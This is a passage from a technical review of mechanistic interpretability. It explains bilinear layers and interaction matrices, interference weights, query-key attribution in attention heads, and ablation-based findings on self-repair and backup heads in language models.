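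### Features that never fire together

Measurements on sampled text give no direct evidence about features that were never active together in the sample, and a sample contains only a small share of the possible combinations. The crosscoder study computed its average interactions from just 10,000 tokens. The averages also leave out tokens where a pair's interaction is zero, so a pair that appeared once can rank above one that appeared thousands of times.

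PolySAE assigns an interaction strength to every pair of features, including pairs that never occurred together. But for those pairs the product zᵢzⱼ was always zero during training, so no training example tested the strength. It follows from coordinates learned from each feature's combinations with other features. SPEX can create unusual combinations by hiding inputs, but only from what is already in the prompt.

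However, the network's weights determine how two features would interact even if no text has ever activated both, so researchers have tried to read interactions directly from the weights.

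## Bilinear and polynomial layers

Feature interactions are hard to read from the weights of an ordinary MLP layer, but much easier to read from those of a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of numbers instead of applying a function such as ReLU.

### Why ordinary layers are hard to read

If a neuron squared the sum of its inputs instead of applying ReLU, expanding (x1 + x2 + x3)² would give only squares and products of two inputs. A cube would also give products of three. Smooth activation functions such as GELU behave like an infinite series of powers, so they generally produce products of any number of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, describe the resulting interactions as "typically of all orders". Such a series breaks down at ReLU's sharp corner, but a single ReLU neuron can still make any number of inputs interact, since the three-input AND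 neuron from the first section can be extended to any number of inputs.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the same difficulty differently. A ReLU layer multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by one if the neuron is on and by zero if it is off, and researchers must run the layer on a particular input to find out which neurons are on. A bilinear layer instead multiplies each weighted sum by another weighted sum, and the weights define both sums before any input is given. Sharkey hopes this will let researchers study how a layer constructs features from simpler ones if there turn out to be too many features to list. He calls this part of his argument speculative.

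### The interaction matrix

A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where x is the input, W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position. Neuron a therefore computes

(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = Σ wₐᵢvₐⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where wₐ and vₐ are its two sets of weights and the sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. Every term is a product of exactly two inputs. (Adding a constant to each weighted sum lets inputs act singly as well.)

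The layer's output in a direction u, such as the score for the digit 5, is a weighted sum of its neurons. This sum equals xᵀMx, where M = Σ uₐwₐvₐᵀ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the output depends only on the sum of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ, so we can replace both with their average. This gives a symmetric matrix Qᵤ, called the interaction matrix, and the output is xᵀQᵤx.

The interaction effect between inputs i and j, measured from a baseline of zero, is 2Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. It does not depend on the other inputs, and there are no three-way interactions. The choice of baseline also matters less, because it changes how far each input moves but not Qᵢⱼ.

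A symmetric matrix also has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which allow us to rewrite the output as

λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern across the inputs, and the patterns' contributions add up. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few patterns describe the layer's output in that direction.

For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x1 × x2, which is a logical AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. The matrix M has a single 1 in the upper right corner, so Q has 0.5 in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output is therefore ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

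| x1 | x2 | Positive pattern | Negative pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two patterns cancel when one input is on, and only the positive pattern contributes when both are on. Each eigenvector still mixes both inputs, so the interaction remains, and a short list of eigenvectors is easy to interpret only if the patterns themselves make sense.

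### Digits and negations

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), the patterns often made sense. The team trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, then computed the eigenvectors for each class. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. In the earlier experiments by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent.

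The team also tried a puzzle in which a classifier follows a hidden rule, answering "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Other researchers had worked out the rule from the original network, using the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply their method to that network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. This network had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector revealed the target picture.

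To test whether eigenvectors affect the model's decisions, the researchers used the weights, without running the model, to design a faint pattern that would activate one eigenvector for the digit 3 but not nine others. Adding the pattern to other images made the model misclassify many of them as 3s, and accuracy fell much more than when they added the same pattern with its pixels scrambled. This is good causal evidence, although only for a very small model.

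For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on children's stories and used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after its MLP layers. One output feature is active on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its interaction matrix resembles an AND gate, in that features that favor negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but neither group has much effect alone. As in the two-input example, the matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

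Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many other features in three language models. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the dictionary. When they trained one autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The language results also depend on data, because the autoencoders learned their features from text.

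Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as SwiGLU layers, at least in small models. SwiGLU is a popular layer that also multiplies two weighted sums but first applies a nonlinear function to one of them. In a comparison of models with about 30 million parameters, those with SwiGLU layers needed 6 percent less training data than those with bilinear layers to reach the same prediction error. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared.

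### What happens when layers are stacked

A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the first, so it can compute products of four inputs. Each further layer doubles the maximum degree, so L layers can produce polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ. This limits the order of interactions, but the limit soon becomes too high to be useful, rising from 8 for three layers to 4,096 for twelve.

Describing each layer explicitly also doesn't give a short description of the whole stack. With 256 inputs, a polynomial of degree eight has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible terms. Three bilinear layers of that width have only about 400,000 weights, which determine the coefficient of every term but don't show which terms matter. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried working backward from the output, treating each eigenvector in one layer as an output direction for the layer before. With 300 dimensions, this gives up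 to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit in a two-layer model and 27 million in a three-layer model. They doubt that this approach alone would be useful for very large models.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues avoid this expansion by analyzing all the layers together. They treat a stack of bilinear layers as a tensor network, a set of multidimensional arrays linked by multiplication and addition. At each point between layers, their algorithm finds the directions that matter most to the whole network's function and discards the rest. In a three-layer model that reads house numbers in photographs, they could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

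When Dooms and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, the network seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions at different depths. When they analyzed the whole network together, they found between 2 and 13. The first two layers mostly added inputs together, and most of the multiplication took place in the last layer, so the model made little use of the eight-way products available to it. These results are encouraging, but recognizing house numbers is a simple task, and the researchers expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. They describe the model's accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but in their results it was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below that of a ReLU network at every depth they tried.

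### Interference weights

Reading weights is also misleading when features overlap. Suppose three feature directions lie at 120 degrees in a plane, as in the first section, and a bilinear neuron squares the input's component along the first direction. The neuron outputs 1 when only feature 1 is on, and 0.25 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is on. It also outputs 1 when features 2 and 3 are on together, because their directions add up to the exact opposite of feature 1's direction and squaring removes the sign. The interaction between features 2 and 3 is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, and it exists only because the directions overlap.

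Ordinary layers have the same problem. Researchers can calculate a virtual weight between any two features by multiplying the matrices that connect them. But if the features share a narrow layer, many virtual weights are interference weights, which either don't help the model's predictions or make them worse. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the connection has a purpose.

Olah and colleagues studied this in toy models, one of which squeezed 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The useful weights were similar in both copies, while the interference weights were not. Comparing copies is therefore one way to tell useful weights from interference, but doing this for a large model would require training it twice and matching up the features.

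They also discuss two tests that are more principled. One compares each weight with the weight the model would have if its features didn't have to share space. The other deletes each weight and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. Both require too much computation for a large model, since two layers with 34 million features each have more than 10¹⁵ connections between them. Methods that need less computation rank a weight by its size, by its average effect on the target feature, by that effect weighted by how active the target is, or by how often it has an effect. The researchers describe all this work as very preliminary.

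A follow-up note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), applies the deletion test to a one-layer transformer trained on text. The model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. When completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection, and whenever it affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

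The researchers measured two properties of the weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions get without it. Helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes, but the most effective weights were mostly helpful, so effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights increased the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for this error), and removing 85 percent increased it by 0.1. The model still had more helpful virtual weights than original parameters.

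A weight can be misleading when read alone because another path may cancel its effect. For example, one feature is active on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. The feature also receives position information through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value.

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text. The researchers used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, which gives up much of the advantage of reading weights without a dataset. A connection between two features that are never active together in the sample would score zero on both measures, but it would still influence the output if an unusual prompt activated both features. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than useful weights do, though they aren't fully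 convinced. They also mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. It seems too early for anyone worried about rare feature combinations to discard interference weights.

### Applying the method to existing models

The main objection to bilinear layers is that developers don't build frontier models with them. One reply is that they could do so with little loss in performance. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs reports training four language models with about 500 million parameters each. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. When the softmax in attention was also replaced with a product, the model needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same prediction error. Riggs estimates that this attention design could be anywhere from 15 percent worse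 to 10 percent better than the standard one, and smaller versions did much worse. These models are also far smaller than frontier models, so the effect on performance at that scale is unknown.

Another reply is to convert a model after training. SwiGLU's nonlinear function has a parameter that makes it linear when set to zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced this parameter to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model on another 280 million. Its prediction error ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. But similar average error doesn't show that the converted model uses the same mechanisms as the original or behaves the same way on rare inputs. Researchers would have to check both before using the converted model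 to explain the original.

Researchers could also leave the model unchanged and approximate its layers with polynomials, but a polynomial fits only over a limited range. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x² stays within about 0.1 of ReLU. At x = 3, it gives 5.8 instead of 3, and at x = −3 it gives 2.8 instead of 0. The approximation is therefore least reliable when an unusual combination of features produces an unusually large total. A higher-degree polynomial can fit a wider range, but it brings back the higher-order interactions.

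Bilinear autoencoders apply the same mathematics to an existing model's activations instead of its layers. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained them on Qwen 3.5, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each unit responds to a pattern of products between activations, so it can represent a curved or clustered set of points that would take several ordinary features. For example, one unit responds to years. When the researchers required each unit to combine only a few directions, five dimensions captured most units well. Without that requirement, the units used nearly all the available dimensions, so the low number of dimensions is partly a result of the requirement.

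The units also changed from one autoencoder to another. Individual units agreed by just 15 to 50 percent between versions that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activity, although the space they covered together agreed by more than 90 percent when the settings were similar. The researchers have not yet tested how removing a unit affects Qwen's behavior. Their results describe how the model arranges information more than how its layers combine it.

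Riggs also argues that bilinear models could be useful even if they never match frontier models. For a task such as driving a car, where mistakes can have serious consequences, a developer might prefer a smaller model built for that task if people could understand it much better.

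## Query-key interactions in attention

An attention head makes features at two positions in the text interact, but the attribution graphs from the first section leave this interaction out. Kamath and colleagues found a way to include it for one prompt at a time. Other researchers have since tried the harder task of describing what a head does across many prompts.

### What frozen attention leaves out

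Attribution graphs are easiest to read when their edges are linear, so that doubling a source feature doubles its effect on the target. Attention isn't linear, because changing a feature can change where the heads attend. Anthropic's researchers therefore recorded the attention patterns on a given prompt and treated them as constants. If a head puts 80 percent of its attention on a word, the graph keeps that weight at 80 percent even if the features change.

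The resulting graph shows what information moved but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the first mention to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name but not why the heads attended to that word rather than another. The graph also adds up the contributions of all the heads, so it doesn't show which ones copied the name. According to Kamath and colleagues, gaps like these make the graphs useless for many prompts.

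### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's score for attending from position q to position k is x_qᵀW_QK x_k, where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. (Models also divide the score by a constant.) In terms of a sparse autoencoder's active features, a fixed bias b and an error e, the two vectors are

x_q = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b + e_q and x_k = Σ cⱼfⱼ + b + e_k.

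Here f is a feature's direction, and a and c are the strengths of the features at the two positions. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀW_QK fⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

This expansion is called QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can rank them by size. If 100 features are active at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, since each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, so a single head has about 2.1 million feature pairs. The ranking is useful only if a few terms are much larger than the rest.

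Each feature-pair term is zero unless both features are active, so it is entirely an interaction effect. As in a bilinear layer, the score contains no higher-order interactions if the normalization step before it is treated as fixed. The number in parentheses depends only on the weights and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these numbers as potentials, which combine with the features' strengths to give the actual score on a given input. As with the virtual weights in the previous section, some large potentials may just be interference. In models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, the potential also depends on how far apart the two positions are.

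### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use a score, researchers also need to know what the head contributed to the graph. This is difficult when two features are many layers apart. Suppose there are ten layers of 12 heads between them. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion, possible routes. There are even more if we count the positions where the information could stop on the way.

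Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. These checkpoints ensure that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The attention part of an edge from feature s to feature t is then

Σₕ aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) × Aₕ,

where aₛ and aₜ are the features' strengths, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices with which head h reads and writes information, and Aₕ is its attention between the two positions. Each term in the sum is the head loading of one head.

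The disadvantage is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. Transcoders had replaced those layers with something simpler, but an edge between checkpoints has to pass through the real layer. The edge's measured strength may be hard to interpret, or may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the two alternatives they tried accumulated more reconstruction error.

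### Matching names and checking facts

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the model copies "Sally" in two stages. First, heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because "first name" features on the query side interact with features for titles on the key side. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" by combining two heuristics, one that matches any name and one that matches names of aunts and uncles.

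Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side of the relevant heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated.

In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contribute separately to the attention score. "Mary" features interact with features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-name features interact with each other. Cross terms, such as those between "Mary" and aunt-name features, contribute little. The score is therefore simpler than the number of possible feature pairs suggests, although Kamath and colleagues also found several smaller interactions.

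The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads, called concordance heads, attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and others, called discordance heads, do so when they don't. The "banana" and "yellow" features raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" have the opposite effects. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

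In the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than the reverse through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may need to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using a feature for numbers that are five apart.

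The banana case is good evidence that a model can base an answer on an interaction. Neither the "banana" feature nor the "red" feature is enough on its own to show that the statement is false. But the discordance heads pass their result to a "discordant statements" feature, which represents the outcome of the interaction. Someone checking features one at a time could find that feature, if the dictionary contained it, without knowing how the model computed it.

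Other heads had simpler roles. When the researchers asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model gave synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a related circuit, in a model retrained to use sparser attention, in which a few heads turn a representation of "large" into one of "small".

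The method sometimes explains only the last part of a computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, attention heads attended to the right option because it carried a "correct answer" feature. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid much of the information that produced the feature, so the researchers could not work out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

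### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a head's scores, but softmax then makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent of the attention. Adding a third position with a score of 4 reduces the first position's share to 12 percent, although every term in its score is unchanged. Features at three or more positions can therefore interact through softmax, even though each score contains only pairwise interactions.

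To explain why a head attended to one option, researchers may need to know what kept it from attending to the others. QK attribution gives the negative terms at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to inspect them manually to find the important ones.

A method called ACC++ takes the competition into account. It builds on *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), which used singular value decomposition to split W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs, but typically 20 or fewer, and often just two or three, accounted for a score once the researchers set aside terms that canceled out. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that scores in a toy model split into a few terms only when a relevant pair of features is present.

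*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which estimates how each earlier component's output along each direction affects the head's attention after softmax. It then removes the most influential contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. A contribution that raises all the scores equally is not counted as influential, because it doesn't change the attention weights.

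They tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 87 components, down from 688 with the previous version of the method. However, an automated test classified only 31 percent of the contributions in Gemma as interpretable, compared with 63 percent in GPT-2 small. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce its contribution.

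In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) do trace credit back through MLP layers. On the same task, their method gave the correct name the most credit on 97 percent of prompts in GPT-2 small. But they had to choose how to divide the credit within each head. One version follows only the key and treats the query as fixed, while another gives the query, key and value a third each. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, because a product depends on both of its factors and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

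### From one prompt to a whole head

A head can have a simple explanation on each prompt and still be complicated overall. ACC++ shows this in GPT-2 small, where one head helps copy the correct name whether that name comes first or second. The head responds to a signal that marks the second item in a pair when the correct name comes second, but relies on more general signals about sentence structure when it comes first.

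In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce heads' attention patterns using one-dimensional query features, each paired with a single key feature. About 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't make it more accurate. The researchers suspect that no reasonable number of such pairs would be enough. This is compatible with Franco and Crovella's result, because two or three directions can account for each score while different inputs use different directions.

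*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for isolating one feature's part in an attention head. The method multiplies each query by a key that matches it on the chosen feature and by one that doesn't, averages each set of products over many prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. In toy models, this recovered the correct number of dimensions for each feature when the head had room to represent all the features separately, but not when they were in superposition.

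Llama 3.1 8B needed only one direction for each of five categories, such as fruits and animals. In prompts about which object is in which box, the attention heads used two or three dimensions for the order of the boxes and nine or ten for the identity of the object. Swapping both the order and identity components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other. However, some of the attention score remained unexplained, and researchers have to know in advance which feature they are looking for.

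Looking at a head's behavior on a wide range of text can reveal functions that nobody was looking for. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for doing this and examines a few heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head, already known to help measure the width of a line of text, also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it would connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested them all, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

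Another head picks out places that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This happens because the head's weights give a country's query and its own cities' keys roughly opposing directions.

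On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the seemingly unrelated word "a". An earlier head, through its own interaction, had written Zambia features onto "a", and these interacted with the "Ivory Coast" feature. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Tracing such chains gets around part of the problem, but Luger and colleagues examine one pair of positions at a time, so they can't see any logic that depends on competition between keys.

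### Computation spread over several heads

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with sparse features that can each use a different mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that heads compute features jointly, but the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it can't be used to explain how those patterns arise.

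Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into simple pieces, which lets them study the patterns directly. In one attention layer of their small model, they found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which form only 720 pairs. All of these pieces are spread over several heads. One pair, whose pieces are active on almost every token, makes most heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query piece sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads.

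Another query piece is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the model's output only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes just before the verb. It interacts with key pieces that respond to those words, and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Looking only at where the query piece is active would therefore be misleading about when it affects the output.

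Luger and colleagues nevertheless say they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They are looking for a behavior that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when several are considered together. Attention to recent tokens doesn't qualify, because one head in Bushnaq's model already puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid the term here, reserving it for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

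## Ablation experiments and self-repair

Researchers usually measure how much a model depends on an attention head by ablating the head and recording how far the output changes. Tracing how the head computes its scores doesn't reveal this dependence. The ablation result can still be badly misleading if another part of the model can do the same job.

### Two redundant heads

Suppose heads A and B each add 1 to the score of the correct word, and a later layer caps the total at 1. This is the OR circuit from the first section, so the output falls only when we remove both heads. Ablating them one at a time makes each look unimportant, just as deleting one of two duplicate genes may leave an organism unharmed.

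The same outputs would also occur if B wrote nothing while A was working and took over only when A was ablated. To distinguish the two arrangements, we have to measure what B writes in the intact model, which is 1 with the cap and 0 with the takeover.

Both arrangements need a nonlinear step. But ablation effects can also fail to add up in a linear network, if one part takes another's output as input. Suppose A adds 2 to the output, and B takes A's contribution as input and adds half of it to the output.

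| Parts present | A adds | B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the output by 3 and removing B lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by only 3. The interaction effect is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1, where the terms are the outputs with both parts, A alone, B alone, and neither. B contributes only when A is present, so removing parts has a multiplicative effect even though the network only scales and adds.

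When two components are connected in series and the later one subtracts from what the earlier one adds, deleting the earlier one appears to trigger self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to a word's score and a later component, which depends on it, subtracts 0.7x. Deleting the early component lowers the score by only 0.3x because the later component stops subtracting.

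Series connection complicates predicting a whole from its parts less than takeover does. Two weights are enough to work out every row of the table above, but predicting a takeover requires knowing when it happens.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found attention heads in GPT-2 small that appear to take over for others. They studied sentences like the one about Mary and John in the previous section, where the model has to name the person mentioned only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. "Negative name movers" lower the score of that name, perhaps to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. "Backup name movers" normally don't copy the name, but start to do so when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

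Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond.

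For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, which they named the hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also compensated by lowering it less when the ablated attention layer was no longer raising it. The two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

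*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) identified a mechanism that explains part of the backup behavior. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier appearance of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's score. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses the word less, and the score partly recovers.

### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text and when only one head is missing. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If the replacement lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

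Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, even for a single head, and sometimes more than made up for the removed head, so the model did better without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably doesn't have a single clear explanation.

Rushing and Nanda found that one cause of self-repair is the normalization step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalization scales up the rest by 2 percent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalization has offset more than half of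 the loss without any other part of the model changing its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

They also found neurons that behave like the subtracting component in their example. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect, though the neuron differed between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors to repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

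Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may refine its prediction layer by layer, with several heads able to do each job. Under this hypothesis, which they call speculative, the first head to detect that a job is needed performs it and writes a signal that it is finished, and a later head performs it if that signal is missing. In support, they note that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text. If the hypothesis is right, the backups are real substitutes.

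### Varying a signal by degrees

Deleting a component compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that was already responding in proportion. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually instead. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, replacing the values of one or two "core" neurons with their values from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

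The team set each core neuron to a dose λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer. For each dose, they measured how much a later direction r (usually a single neuron) helped the correct verdict, by giving r its value from the opposite statement and recording the loss. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

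E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the direction's contribution when the core signal is absent, and γ_r is its response to the signal. The direction relays the signal if γ_r is positive and opposes it, as a "counterweight", if γ_r is negative. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own_r is −1.79 and γ_r is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the signal removed and −0.63 with it reversed. Comparing only the first two states would show 1.16 logits of apparent repair, even though the neuron pushes against the correct answer in all three states.

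A backup that switched on only after enough damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at one half and minus one half. The typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range, which supports a smooth response but doesn't exclude a gentle curve. The responses leveled off beyond full reversal.

Of 81 directions that could receive the core signal, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 relayed it. In GPT-2 small, which was also tested on the name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights.

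Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is present before any damage and that ablation merely releases it. The doses they fitted span values that the core neurons take on ordinary statements, so these couplings probably operate in normal use. Backup heads can still appear normally inactive, as they have been described. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −0.5, a head contributes nothing at the normal dose, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 1 when it is reversed. The head would look like a backup switching on, although its response to the signal had not changed.

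The theory may also explain some of the noise in earlier experiments, because deleting a neuron doesn't always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal.

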